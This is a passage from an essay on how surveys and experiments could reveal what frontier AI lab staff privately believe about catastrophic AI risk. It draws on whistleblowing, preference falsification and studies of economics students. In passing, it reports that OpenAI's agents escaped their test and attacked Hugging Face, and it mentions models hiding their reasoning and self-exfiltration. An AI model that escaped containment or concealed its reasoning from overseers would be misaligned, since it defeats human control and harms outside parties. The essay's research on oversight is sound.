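A few weeks after the apology, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for a "right to warn" about serious AI risks and arguing that ordinary whistleblower protections were not enough. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains, for example, that California's main statute protects workers who report a breach of the law, but not those who warn of a serious public danger when their company has broken no law. Much of what worries lab researchers, such as a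 model that hides its reasoning, is legal. SB 53, the California law that Anthropic supported, narrows this gap by protecting staff in safety roles who report a catastrophic danger.

OpenAI also published its policy on raising concerns, and supplied a link to a file marked October 2024 when Future of Life Institute (2025) surveyed the companies. In July 2025 AI Whistleblower Initiative (2025), a non-profit that supports lab staff with concerns, said that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral had published nothing equivalent. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* found OpenAI's policy short on specific guarantees. Reports go through the company's legal team, which would also have to defend the company against them. OpenAI can dismiss most of its staff without giving a reason, and dismissal could cost them their future payouts.

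Staff seem to expect subtler penalties than dismissal. One insider quoted in *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal to labs to publish their whistleblowing policies, expected "subtle, indirect consequences" for using official channels. In *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, host Nathan Labenz summarised the initiative's survey of lab insiders. Most didn't know whether their employer had a whistleblowing policy, and about half doubted that they could tell whether something they had seen was serious. No respondent was confident that regulators would understand their concerns. That unanimity suggests a small or like-minded sample, and the initiative attracts people who have thought about reporting something. Labenz has a personal reason to take the subject seriously, because OpenAI dropped him from its outside testing of GPT-4 after he took his concerns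 to its board.

Communications departments also affect what the public hears. A large company usually lets employees talk to reporters or appear on podcasts only if it trusts them not to embarrass it in the press, and its press officers often ask to edit the recording. A researcher who wants permission next time may learn to say "self-exfiltration" instead of saying that a model could escape from the data centre. Even if everything she says is true, listeners may think she is less worried than she is.

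Loyalty has a similar effect. If a safety researcher's remark becomes a headline, executives may trust her whole team less, so she risks her colleagues' influence as well as her own. Perrigo (2024), in *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought*, writes that Gladstone AI, a company the US State Department paid to report on AI risks, spoke with more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. One insider feared that a lab couldn't contain the AGI it expected to build soon. Many of those with concerns thought they would lose their say in later decisions if they went public.

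Gladstone's interviews show that by early 2024 some lab staff were saying things in private that they had decided not to say in public. The interviews don't measure how common worry was among lab staff, because the project was, in the words of Gladstone's chief executive, a "clearing house" for worried researchers.

### Preference falsification and pluralistic ignorance

In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran uses the term preference falsification for saying in public something other than what one believes in private. In his account, people decide what to say by weighing the satisfaction of being honest against the approval or punishment they expect. They expect less punishment as more people say the same thing, so each person has a threshold number of others who must speak before she will.

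Suppose that ten engineers all privately think their lab should slow down. Each has a threshold, which is the number of colleagues who must speak publicly before they will. Nine of them have thresholds of one, two, three and so on up to nine, and the tenth also has a threshold of one. At first, nobody speaks. Then, after a bad week, the tenth engineer stops caring what happens to her and speaks out. The engineer with a threshold of one follows, then the engineer with a threshold of two, and so on until all ten have spoken. But if the engineer with a threshold of three had been slightly more cautious and waited for four, only three people would have spoken. Outsiders would hear ten critics in one case and three in the other, although all ten engineers hold the same opinion in both.

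People may also misjudge one another through pluralistic ignorance, in which many people share a doubt but each thinks it is rare. Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found in 1993 that Princeton students believed the average student was more comfortable with drinking on campus than they were themselves. At a lab, an engineer frightened by a test result might see her colleagues working calmly and conclude that they aren't frightened, while they conclude the same about her. One public statement can correct this mistake and make it safer for the next person to speak.

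Kuran used thresholds to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone. He also noted that once the regimes fell, people who had been content with them had reason to claim they had always opposed them. So after many people have stated their views honestly, others may falsely claim to agree because that is the easiest thing to do.

### From the July letter to the October firings

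In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents had escaped their test and attacked Hugging Face, employees of several frontier labs signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Fortune (2026) reports more than 1,100 signatories, and Nolan reports more than 1,300. Both numbers are large, but the signatories came from several companies, and Anthropic alone had about 5,300 employees by the end of September.

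Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist were among the signatories, so an engineer who added her name was agreeing with her bosses. Signing therefore carried little professional risk, and her signature is weak evidence of how strongly she felt. The request was also modest, since someone who puts the risk of extinction at 1% could want tools for slowing down in case things go wrong.

On 8 September Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, posted that for the first time he was asking himself whether things were moving too fast, and that he wasn't sure. A few hours later Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026), a summary of a CNN report. Coxon had spent three years working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that both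 companies were "gambling with our lives".

Coxon's statement was costly to him. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he left after four months at Anthropic, where stock starts to vest after six. He still owned equity in OpenAI, which he had just publicly accused of irresponsibility, drawing more than 115 million views within about a day. A person doesn't normally do this unless he believes what he is saying. But his more important claim was that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) also quotes him as saying that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express fear in private. Giving up stock is evidence of his own belief, but it doesn't make him a better judge of what his colleagues think.

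Some of those colleagues then confirmed it. Evan Hubinger replied publicly that Coxon was right and gave his own estimate of more than 10% within the next decade. Samuel Marks wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction, and also said that concern rises with seniority. Neither reply shows how many people agree. Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", but someone who puts the chance at 0.5% could say the same, and he gave a number only for himself.

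Hubinger also said that the danger from today's public models remains low, according to *Anthropic Whistleblower Breaks Down the Path* (2026). Zeteo reports that Coxon told CNN much the same, and that the idea of AI making itself more intelligent scared him more than anything current models can do. So their fear is based more on an argument about where the technology is going than on private evidence.

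A *New York Times* report republished in The Irish Times describes the reaction inside the labs. One Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying." Another wrote that "Jacob took the group chat public" and called this a good thing. These messages suggest that pluralistic ignorance poorly describes the people in that chat, because they already knew their colleagues were worried but had no colleague willing to say so publicly. Pluralistic ignorance could still have been common among staff outside such chats, especially if leogao is right that most people at a lab have no strong view and rarely discuss the subject.

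Others followed within days:

- Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that AI companies needed to slow down.
- Pamela Mishkin, formerly of OpenAI, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff on 10 September. It aims to help workers hold their companies to their safety commitments, and she urged those who stayed to think about how to use their leverage.
- Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote on 11 September that he was worried AI "will kill us all".

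The same week, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, according to two people at the meeting. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, which lobbies for regulation, called it "a bit of a dam break" after a long period in which people feared seeming too alarmist.

Kuran's model fits this sequence well. Coxon told an interviewer that his decision was mostly a gradual emotional process that eventually "kind of snapped", which is how reaching the model's threshold would feel. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge notes that he had never before spoken publicly about his fears, so a search for worried lab staff on 7 September would have missed him.

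But the same events could have happened if staff had changed their minds over the summer. Nine of the employees interviewed for the *New York Times* report said that the Hugging Face attack had led staff at three labs to meet and discuss what to do. Some employees joked that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed, which is evidence against years of enforced silence. Probably some staff changed their minds and others began to say in public what they already believed. The chat messages show that at least some of the worry predated the resignation, but not whether it predated July.

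The number of public statements doesn't show how many staff share the view. Ten statements imply 200 worried employees if one in 20 speaks out, but only 20 if half do. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), people widely took Hubinger's post for either a communications disaster or calculated fear marketing before Anthropic's listing, and both readings are about his motives rather than his numbers. If the post was a disaster, he was speaking for himself, and his words are better evidence of what he believes. Anyone who thinks it was marketing has to explain why he added that Anthropic had no plan for aligning a superintelligent system.

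The non-profit Palisade Research published video interviews at frominside.ai with 12 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Czech site SMARTmania summarises them in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the chance of human extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more, a figure he considers absurdly high, and said he would leave if he didn't think his work directly reduced the risk. His colleague Mary Phuong invited viewers to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her.

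Palisade admits that its sample is unrepresentative. It approached people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and safety teams are over-represented. It had recorded 22 interviews and published 12. Only one of the 12, Jeffrey Ladish, had worked at Anthropic, and he had left. So the interviews are good evidence that some insiders hold high estimates of AI risk and can explain them, but they don't show how common such estimates are.

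A 10% estimate is also less unusual than the September headlines suggested. SMARTmania reports that AI Impacts surveyed researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The 1,489 people who answered its question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment gave a median of 10% and a mean of 18%. Nanda's minimum equals the median among these researchers, most of whom presumably don't work at frontier labs. Hubinger's estimate covers only a single decade, so comparing it directly with theirs understates how high it is.

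By October some staff were organising openly. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes a small group of elite researchers who publicly challenge their executives. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some of them had criticised. These researchers can speak out because few people have their skills. Top pay packages have reached hundreds of millions of dollars, their stock may vest on favourable terms, and their employers mostly let them post what they like.

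A researcher whom rival labs would readily hire can say what she believes, while a lawyer or an office manager at the same company may not feel able to, and this skews what the public hears. Even researchers face limits. On 1 October OpenAI fired three outspoken safety researchers, saying they had mishandled information. Whatever the real reason, other employees may have become more reluctant to speak, which would make silence at OpenAI after that date harder to interpret.

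### Leaders who warn and staff who don't believe them

The reverse can also happen, with company leaders talking about extinction while much of the staff doesn't take it seriously. Coxon said that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", although he thought Anthropic's staff understood them well. He had worked at OpenAI for most of his three years in the industry, so his claim about its staff is the part of his testimony he was best placed to judge.

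The BBC spoke with several people who had worked at companies such as OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind, according to *Jo të gjithë punonjësit e AI-së besojnë se inteligjenca artificiale mund të* on the Albanian site Mesazhi. Some were openly scornful of the warnings, responding with "Lol" and "Haaaaaa". A former OpenAI employee who had known Coxon there thought his new fear was exaggerated and lacked detail. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, said there was no real evidence that AI models would inevitably pursue goals that lead to people's deaths.

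Laughter is hard to interpret, however. Rishub Jain, who worked at DeepMind for seven years and now runs an AI safety research company, said people were joking partly because the warnings that AI would kill everyone were not new to them. Someone who has heard the argument for ten years may laugh at the headlines and still think there is a 5% chance of extinction.

Preference falsification could also hide scepticism. At a company whose founders left a rival over safety, an engineer who thinks the talk of extinction is nonsense may keep this to herself, or repeat a respectable estimate of 10% when asked. Mesazhi names OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind as places where the BBC's interviewees had worked, but not Anthropic, where such an engineer would have the most reason to be quiet. If sceptics there do hide their views, what Anthropic's staff say would overstate the risk they believe in, while what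 staff at a company like Meta say might understate it.

A belief that is "not deeply internalized" may still be sincere. An engineer can honestly put the risk at 10% and then not think about it again for a year. A survey would record her estimate correctly, but the belief has little influence on how she works, and a colleague who watched her for a month would guess that she put the risk near zero. This may be why people who know the same staff describe them so differently.

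### How to measure what people hide

A list experiment lets people reveal an opinion without anyone learning who holds it. Researchers divide the staff at random into two groups and show one of them four harmless statements:

- My team has too many meetings.
- I expect to be working here in three years.
- I would like to work from home more often.
- My company releases products too slowly.

Each person reports how many of the statements she agrees with, but not which. The other group sees the same four and a fifth, "My company should stop training stronger models until it can control them." Suppose the average count is 1.9 in the first group and 2.3 in the second. Because chance decided who was in which group, the two groups should agree with the four harmless statements equally often, so the extra 0.4 must come from the fifth:

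$$2.3-1.9=0.4$$

About 40% of staff agree with the statement, although nobody can tell whether a person who answered "three" is one of them. If only 25% agree when researchers ask them directly and by name, then about 15% of staff are hiding their opinion.

The political scientists James Kuklinski, Michael Cobb and Martin Gilens used this method in a 1997 study. They estimated that roughly four in ten white Southerners in the United States would be angry if a black family moved in next door, which many would not admit to an interviewer.

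The method works only if people count honestly and the fifth statement doesn't change how they answer the other four, as it might if it reminds them of a recent incident. Anyone who agrees with all five statements also reveals her view by answering "five", so researchers should choose four harmless statements that few people would all accept.

The larger problem with a list experiment is its imprecision. If individual counts have a standard deviation of about 1 and each group has 300 people, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{1/300+1/300}$, or 0.08. An estimate of 40% would then have a 95% interval from about 24% to 56%. Asking all 600 people directly would give an interval of about four points either way. To get a list experiment within five points, researchers would need more than 6,000 respondents. Anthropic has fewer employees than that, so they would have to pool several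 labs and could not compare them.

Nobody seems to have run such an experiment at a frontier lab. It would be worth running twice, the second time with a fifth statement such as "Talk of AI killing everyone is mostly nonsense", since staff may hide that view too.

Anonymous polls are simpler and need fewer people. AIWI has designed one with Coventry University for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. Every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer. To keep out impostors, AIWI controls how people reach the survey and includes trivial questions that only insiders could answer. AIWI plans to publish a report, but the questions are more about barriers to speaking up than the size of the risk.

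Verifying survey responses makes it harder to keep respondents anonymous. AIWI promises on its survey page that it collects no metadata, then says it will monitor metadata on how respondents complete the survey. A wary employee might notice this and leave the survey. Questions about job, team and length of service make the answers more useful, but they also make it easier to identify someone in a team of eight. An organisation that helps whistleblowers will probably hear more from worried staff than from contented ones, however well it protects them.

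General polls of AI researchers can't show what lab employees believe, or whether they would say the same in front of their manager. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, but that survey covered the whole profession.

Personal choices can be evidence of what people believe but won't say. An engineer who privately expects a catastrophe has less reason to save for retirement, so researchers could compare the pension contributions of lab engineers with those of similar engineers elsewhere. But an engineer might also contribute little because she expects AI to make everyone rich, or because she already has $10 million in shares. She might contribute a lot because she expects AI to take her job.

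Saving is also a weak signal of private belief at the risk estimates most insiders give. If the engineer puts the risk at 10% over the next decade, there is still a 90% chance she will need the money, so she should value a dollar saved for ten years from now only a tenth less than someone who sees no danger, and her contributions would hardly change. Someone who agrees with Irving that the odds are even, and expects the outcome within ten years, should value it half as much and might well stop saving. Pension records could therefore identify a few people with extreme views, but they couldn't distinguish an engineer who privately believes the risk is 10% from one who believes it is 1%.

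## How a study could separate selection from influence

Suppose a survey finds that lab staff put the risk of catastrophe at 8% on average and that similar people outside put it at 15%. The 7-point gap is the sum of six terms, from selection at entry to the difference between stated and held views, and the survey doesn't show how large any of them is.

Adding questions to a one-time survey does little to separate selection from influence. If people with three years' service give lower risk estimates than new recruits, the work may have calmed them. But the lab may also have hired calmer people three years ago, or the more worried people hired that year may have left. Asking staff what they thought before they joined relies on their memory, and Kunda's review suggests that people's wishes affect what they remember. Researchers need to question the same people more than once, ideally before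 and after a change in only one of the possible causes.

### What each explanation predicts

The table shows what we should expect at each moment if a single explanation accounted for the whole gap.

| Explanation | Before joining | First year | Vesting or listing dates | After a public disclosure | After leaving | Anonymous and signed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection at entry | Full gap already there | Nobody changes | No change | Staff and outsiders move alike | No change | Same |
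| Selective exit | No gap | Average shifts, individuals don't | Average jumps if people resign | Average shifts if worried staff resign | Leavers differ from stayers, as they did before | Same |
| Money | No gap until an offer arrives | Gradual change, mostly in support for slowing down | Views shift as staff become free to sell or leave | Staff discount news that hurts their employer | Views drift back once the shares are sold | Same, because the bias is sincere |
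| Colleagues | No gap | Change towards the team's view | No change | Teams move together | Drift towards new colleagues' views | Same, unless people conform only in speech |
| Private evidence | No gap | Change when access begins, up or down | No change | Outsiders catch up | No sudden change | Same |
| Stated and held views differ | No gap in held views | Signed answers change, anonymous ones don't | Signed answers become franker | Signed answers change once others speak | Signed answers become franker | Different |

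Selection at entry and concealment are easy to distinguish from the other explanations, because only selection produces the whole gap before anyone starts work and only concealment makes signed answers differ consistently from anonymous ones. Money, colleagues and private evidence are harder to tell apart because the effects of all three begin in the first year. To separate them, researchers have to use events that change one but not the others, such as the vesting of an employee's shares.

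### Recruits and people who said no

The obvious design is a panel, which means questioning the same people repeatedly, starting before any of them joins a lab. A panel of recruits alone isn't enough, because their views might have changed anyway. Researchers therefore also follow people who received an offer and declined it. In this invented example, both groups answer when they receive the offer and again a year later:

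| | At the offer | A year later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruits | 12% | 8% | −4 |
| People who declined | 14% | 15% | +1 |
| Difference | −2 | −7 | −5 |

This calculation is called difference-in-differences. The people who declined rose by one point, so the recruits would presumably also have risen by one, to 13%, had they stayed outside. They are at 8%, so the lab's estimated influence is minus 5 points. The other 2 points of the final gap are due to selection, because they were there at the start.

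This comparison is valid only if both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Researchers can check this by also surveying everyone a year before the offers. If the recruits' risk estimates fell from 14% to 12% during that year while the others' stayed at 14%, the decline began before the lab had any influence on them. If that trend had continued, the lab would account for only 3 of the 5 points.

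Temporary moods can cause an error in the other direction. Suppose both groups normally put the risk at 13%, but people tend to accept an offer in a calm month and refuse it in a worried one. Even without the lab's influence, the recruits' estimates would have risen by a point and the others' would have fallen by a point, returning both to 13%. The lab's influence would then be minus 7 points.

The most serious mistake is to lose touch with people who resign. Suppose 100 recruits start with a mean risk estimate of 12%, and ten of them who put the risk at 50% leave the lab and stop answering. The mean of the remaining 90 is 7.8%. That would look almost exactly like the fall in the table, though nobody had changed their mind. Researchers have to keep surveying the people who leave and keep them in the recruit group.

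Surveying candidates when they receive an offer may also be too late. A candidate who has just been offered millions of dollars in shares already has a reason to think well of the lab, and an applicant who suspects the company will see her answers may say what she thinks it wants to hear. Sun's friend at Berkeley described classmates who chose dissertation topics to suit the labs two years before they joined one. A better panel would start with first-year doctoral students in machine learning and wait for some of them to take lab jobs. This would be slow and inefficient. If 5% joined a lab each year, a panel of 2,000 would produce only 100 recruits a year.

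People who narrowly missed an offer are in one respect a better comparison than people who declined one, because they wanted the job. If the last few places depended on small differences in interview scores, the near misses should also be much like those who just got in. But candidates rejected by one lab often join another. If a third of the near misses joined a rival that changed their views by the same 5 points, the measured difference between the groups would shrink to 3.3 points. Researchers can correct for this by dividing by the difference between the groups in the share who work at any frontier lab, here two-thirds, which gives 5 again. The method also fails if interviewers judged candidates partly on their attitude to the company's mission, since the two groups' views would then have differed before anyone was hired.

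### Whether economics makes students selfish

Economists have debated a similar question for decades. In many experiments, economics students behave more selfishly than other students, either because studying economics makes people more selfish or because more selfish people choose to study it.

Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993), in *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?*, had students play a game for money in which each of two players earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn less if both defect than if both cooperate. Over 267 games, economics majors defected 60.4% of the time and other students 38.8%. Part of the gap arose because a larger share of economics majors were men, who defected more often, but about 17 percentage points remained after the researchers controlled for sex, year of study and the rules of the game.

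To see whether the training was responsible, they compared younger students with older ones in the versions of the game that didn't allow promises:

| | First two years | Last two years | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics majors | 73.7% defect | 70.0% | −3.7 |
| Other students | 53.7% defect | 40.2% | −13.5 |

Most students seem to become more cooperative at university, but economics majors hardly do. A difference-in-differences estimate of the influence of economics is about 10 points. However, the younger and older students were different people, so the same pattern could appear if the more cooperative students switched from economics to another subject, even if the lectures had no effect.

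Frank and colleagues also ran a small panel, asking students in September and again in December whether they would report a billing error in their favour and return a lost envelope containing $100. Answers moved towards dishonesty most often in a microeconomics class whose teacher emphasised game theory, less often in one taught by a specialist on Maoist China, and least often in an astronomy class. Before the lectures, the two economics classes had given almost identical answers. This is better evidence of influence, because the effect was larger where students had more exposure to the supposed cause, but it measures only what students said they would do. Yezer, Goldfarb and Poppen replied in *Does Studying Economics Discourage Cooperation?* (1996) with an experiment in which they dropped envelopes of cash in classrooms and got more back from economics students. In *Do Economists Make Bad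 Citizens?* (1996), Frank, Gilovich and Regan conceded that field experiments and classroom surveys were ambiguous, but maintained that economics teaches people to expect selfishness from others, and that people who expect it tend to defect.

Every semester, the University of Zurich asked each student whether to add 7 Swiss francs to their fees for a fund that lends to needy students, and 5 francs for one that supports foreigners. Frey and Meier (2003), in *Are Political Economists Selfish and Indoctrinated?*, followed the decisions of 28,586 students over five semesters. Of the economics students, 61.8% gave to at least one fund, compared with 68.7% of the others. The gap already existed when students first registered, before they had attended any lectures.

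Frey and Meier's next result shows how selection can look like influence. Economics students who had passed their exams and reached the advanced stage were about 7 points less likely to give than one would expect from the gap among beginners and the behaviour of other advanced students. Two years of economics could explain this, but so could selection, because many students fail those exams and the advanced students were therefore a different group from the beginners. When Frey and Meier compared each student only with his or her own earlier decisions, the effect disappeared. Students who later chose business courses had been less generous from the start, with 61% giving in the first two years against 73% of those who later chose economics proper.

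The Zurich study gives weaker evidence about influence than about selection. Its comparison of students with themselves could use only the 7,129 who changed their decision about giving at least once. The estimated effect of each extra semester of economics was close to zero, but the margin of error was wide enough that a student's chance of giving could have fallen from one in two to about one in three after eight semesters. The students also had no financial stake comparable to $10 million in lab shares. The study is a good model for research on labs, but its result for economics students may not hold there.

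### How many people a study needs

Estimates of AI risk vary so much between people that a small study would find nothing. Write $\delta$ for the influence that researchers hope to detect and $\sigma_\Delta$ for the standard deviation of individual changes over the year. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma_\Delta^2}{\delta^2}$$

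A standard deviation of about 20 points for people's answers seems reasonable, given the skewed answers to the 2023 survey of AI researchers. If a person's answers a year apart have a correlation of 0.7, the changes have a standard deviation of $20\sqrt{2(1-0.7)}$, or 15.5 points. Detecting an influence of 5 points then takes about 150 people in each group, and detecting 2.5 points takes about 600.

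Most people invited to the study won't answer both times. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked AI experts to rate harms over three rounds. Of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track, 20% completed the survey, and 79% of the full panel of 272 finished all three rounds. At those rates, a study would have to invite about 950 people per group for 150 to answer both times. It would have to invite 1,900 per group at the response rates of a tenth that Field and, according to SMARTmania, AI Impacts obtained.

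Anthropic alone has hired enough people for such a study, since its staff grew by about 4,200 between 2025 and September 2026. But if four in five candidates accept their offers, only about 1,050 people would have declined, so researchers would probably need several labs to take part.

A few extreme answers can also outweigh the rest in a group's mean. If one person in a group of 150 moves from 20% to 80%, the mean rises by 0.4 percentage points. Researchers should decide beforehand whether they will compare means, medians or the share of people above 10%, because otherwise they could pick whichever gave the result they expected.

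### Shares given out at random

The cleanest way to learn whether owning shares changes people's views is to give shares to randomly chosen people. In *Valuing Peace*, Jha and Shayo (2019) did this with 1,345 Jewish Israeli voters before the March 2015 election. They randomly assigned 1,036 of them to receive $50 or $100 in Israeli or Palestinian shares, or vouchers to buy shares, and encouraged them to trade weekly for up to seven weeks. The other 309 received none.

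Two days after the election, 30.9% of the people assigned shares reported voting for left-wing parties, which favoured restarting peace talks, compared with 24.8% of the others. Support for right-wing parties was 31.2% among those assigned shares and 35.8% among the others. About a fifth of those assigned shares never took part, so the effect on those who did was larger, roughly 7 points for the left.

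Participants might have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. To prevent this, Jha and Shayo asked all political questions in surveys separate from the financial ones. The political surveys were among 110 that members of the online panel received in those two months. When the researchers asked participants what could be learned from the financial study, one mentioned the elections and seven mentioned politics in some other way.

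Self-interest doesn't seem to explain the effect, even though peace talks tend to raise share prices. Jha and Shayo made a third of the shareholders sell all their shares just before the vote, and the effect on them was at least as strong. People who had held shares also didn't expect a peace deal to benefit them personally any more than the others. They did pay more attention to financial news and became somewhat more optimistic about what peace would do for Israel's economy. When Jha and Shayo reached 943 of the participants again a year later, a slightly smaller shift remained.

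If lab equity works the same way, it changes what an engineer reads and thinks about, and selling her shares won't undo the change. She follows AI companies' revenue and learns how much a slowdown would cost them, and she still knows this after she sells. Money would then have biased her judgment of AI risk, but that judgment wouldn't shift on the day she becomes free to sell.

It would be worth repeating Jha and Shayo's experiment with Anthropic's shares, which anyone has been able to buy since 19 November. Researchers could give $100 of them to randomly chosen machine-learning students, and $100 of shares in a food company to others. After some weeks of trading, a separate survey would ask both groups for the probability of catastrophe and whether AI development should slow down. If money works as the earlier arithmetic suggests, the answers about slowing down should change more than the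 probabilities. However, $100 is a poor substitute for $10 million, because, as Jha and Shayo acknowledge, larger stakes could also create a direct incentive.

### Before and after a date

Researchers could use vesting dates to study the effect of the large sums that staff actually hold. In any given week, some of Anthropic's recruits have just passed six months, when their stock starts to vest, and others will pass it a few weeks later. Both groups hear the same news and work in the same place, so a consistent difference in their answers would point to money as the cause. This comparison could miss effects that don't coincide with vesting. An engineer knows the date in advance and may start thinking more freely a month before it, or she may take a year to get used to the money.

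The end of a lock-up is less useful because it comes on the same day for everyone at a company. When Anthropic's staff can sell more shares early in 2027, researchers could compare them with OpenAI's staff, who have no listed shares, but OpenAI may have news that month that affects the comparison.

September 2026 shows how bad this problem can be. Ghaffary (2026), in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*, reports that OpenAI appointed the safety researcher Paul Christiano to its non-profit board in the same week that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Christiano warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, while executives at OpenAI and Nvidia heralded an "AGI era". Amodei's essay on slowing down followed four days after the resignation. If a survey had found lab staff more worried in October than in August, nobody could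 have said which of these events caused the change.

A continuous survey would help. Researchers could question a fresh random sample of 50 staff and 50 outsiders every week, so they would have answers from just before and just after any event. A one-week average would be uncertain by about 2.8 points, and a four-week average by about 1.4. This design is best suited to testing the effect of private evidence. If staff were more worried than outsiders because they knew about an incident, the gap should narrow when the lab publishes it. The gap may stay open if the published version leaves out what alarmed the staff. It may also narrow for other reasons, such as newspapers presenting the incident more dramatically than the engineers would.

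### Access and colleagues

Comparing teams that see unreleased models with teams that don't is mostly uninformative, because people choose their teams. A lab could avoid this problem by giving a new internal model to its engineers in random order. If half of them get it four weeks before the rest, any difference in their risk estimates during that month comes from using the model. This study would probably understate the effect, since engineers who have the model will talk about it with those who don't. It would also miss anything that staff learn from incident reports instead of from daily use.

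Researchers could also study the outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to place inside their companies. These evaluators will see much of the private evidence and work among the staff, but they won't own shares. If they recorded their risk estimates before starting and every few months afterward, researchers could compare how their estimates and those of new employees changed. METR's researchers had similar access for eleven weeks, but they studied the speed of progress.

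To test the influence of colleagues, researchers could randomly assign new engineers, within the limits of their skills, to teams with different views on AI risk and see whether the engineers' answers move towards those of their teammates.

A survey at a Harvard event in March 2026 gives some idea of how quickly talk can change a person's estimate of AI risk. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes on why he expects superhuman AI to kill everyone. He then spent 35 minutes discussing it with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who raised objections, and took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Kestin and Soares wrote, reports that the mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9% among the 89 people whose answers before and after could be matched. Of the 35 who changed their answer, 29 raised it.

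People who had heard little about the subject moved most:

| Prior familiarity | People | Mean change |
|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | −4 |

Only two of the experts changed their answer, so the fall in their estimates means little. The other results suggest that a lab's culture would change a recruit from an ordinary software firm much more than someone like Carlsmith, who had studied the arguments for years. The groups started with similar estimates, and afterwards the people more familiar with the subject had lower estimates on average. Someone who surveyed the audience only at the end might have concluded that knowledge makes people less worried, even though the difference had appeared that evening.

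The Harvard survey had no control group, but that matters less than usual over a single hour, because little else happened to change people's minds. Social pressure is a bigger concern, since people who have just listened to a speaker may give the answer he argued for. Another 40 people answered only beforehand, because they didn't stay or didn't reply afterwards. If their minds hadn't changed, the average rise would be 4.4 points instead of 6.4. Kestin and Soares also didn't question the audience again weeks later, when the effect may have faded. Field's survey did have a control. He gave each respondent one of four passages at random, and one of them, a *WIRED* article, mentioned neither AGI nor extinction.

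### People who leave, and answers without names

Following people after they leave can separate explanations that look identical while they are employed. Suppose an engineer, answering under her own name, put the risk from AI at 8% in every yearly survey, then at 20% in a survey one month after resigning. If her anonymous answers had been 20% all along, she was hiding her view. If they were also 8%, her estimate changed when she left, perhaps because she no longer needed to believe that her work was right. But wanting to justify giving up her job, particularly if she resigned publicly, could also raise her estimate. Her answer from before she decided to leave is therefore better evidence than anything she says afterwards.

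To measure concealment directly, researchers could randomly assign staff to answer anonymously or under their names. Some staff would still hide their views, because promising anonymity doesn't remove embarrassment. A contributor to *Existential risk from AI survey results* recalled feeling uneasy about giving an honest estimate of 65% in a 2020 survey of AI safety and strategy researchers because respected colleagues might say 10%, even though the survey was probably anonymous.

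Anonymous surveys can also mislead because the people who reply may differ from those who don't. When Frey and Meier surveyed Zurich students anonymously, 73% said they gave to the funds, but according to the university's records, 68% did. Some respondents may have lied, or generous students may have been more willing to fill in a questionnaire, and Frey and Meier couldn't tell which.

### Who could do this now

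The labs could run the best experiments, because they control start dates, teams and access to models. If a lab has hired 200 people to start in the spring, it could randomly assign each of them to begin in March or September, and survey them all in August. Both groups would have accepted the job, so selection couldn't explain a difference between them. Staff may not answer frankly if their employer runs the survey, so an outside institute would have to hold the answers and publish the results whatever they were.

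An institute could also, without the labs' permission, recruit the doctoral students, run the experiment with shares, and find former employees through their public profiles. If AI Impacts can still contact the people who answered its 2023 survey, it already has a baseline for any who have since joined a lab. Even 100 such people would be worth questioning again, alongside similar respondents who stayed in universities.

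A regulator could require each lab to report how many people leave each team every quarter, which would show whether safety staff resign unusually often. It could also have labs pass on an independent researcher's invitation to take part in the study to current staff, former staff and candidates who turned down an offer. Answering should be voluntary, because people who think they are being inspected will protect their company.

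Some of this has a deadline, because researchers can study the easing of Anthropic's lock-up only if they question staff before it happens.

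## What insiders believed in tobacco, fossil fuels, nuclear power and virology

Nobody has run these studies on AI lab staff, but people in older industries have judged the hazards of their own work for decades, and in some cases we now know whether they were right. Insiders who misled the public may have believed something false, or they may have known the truth and kept quiet. An outsider needs to know which, because asking insiders in confidence helps only if they know the truth.

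### Cigarettes

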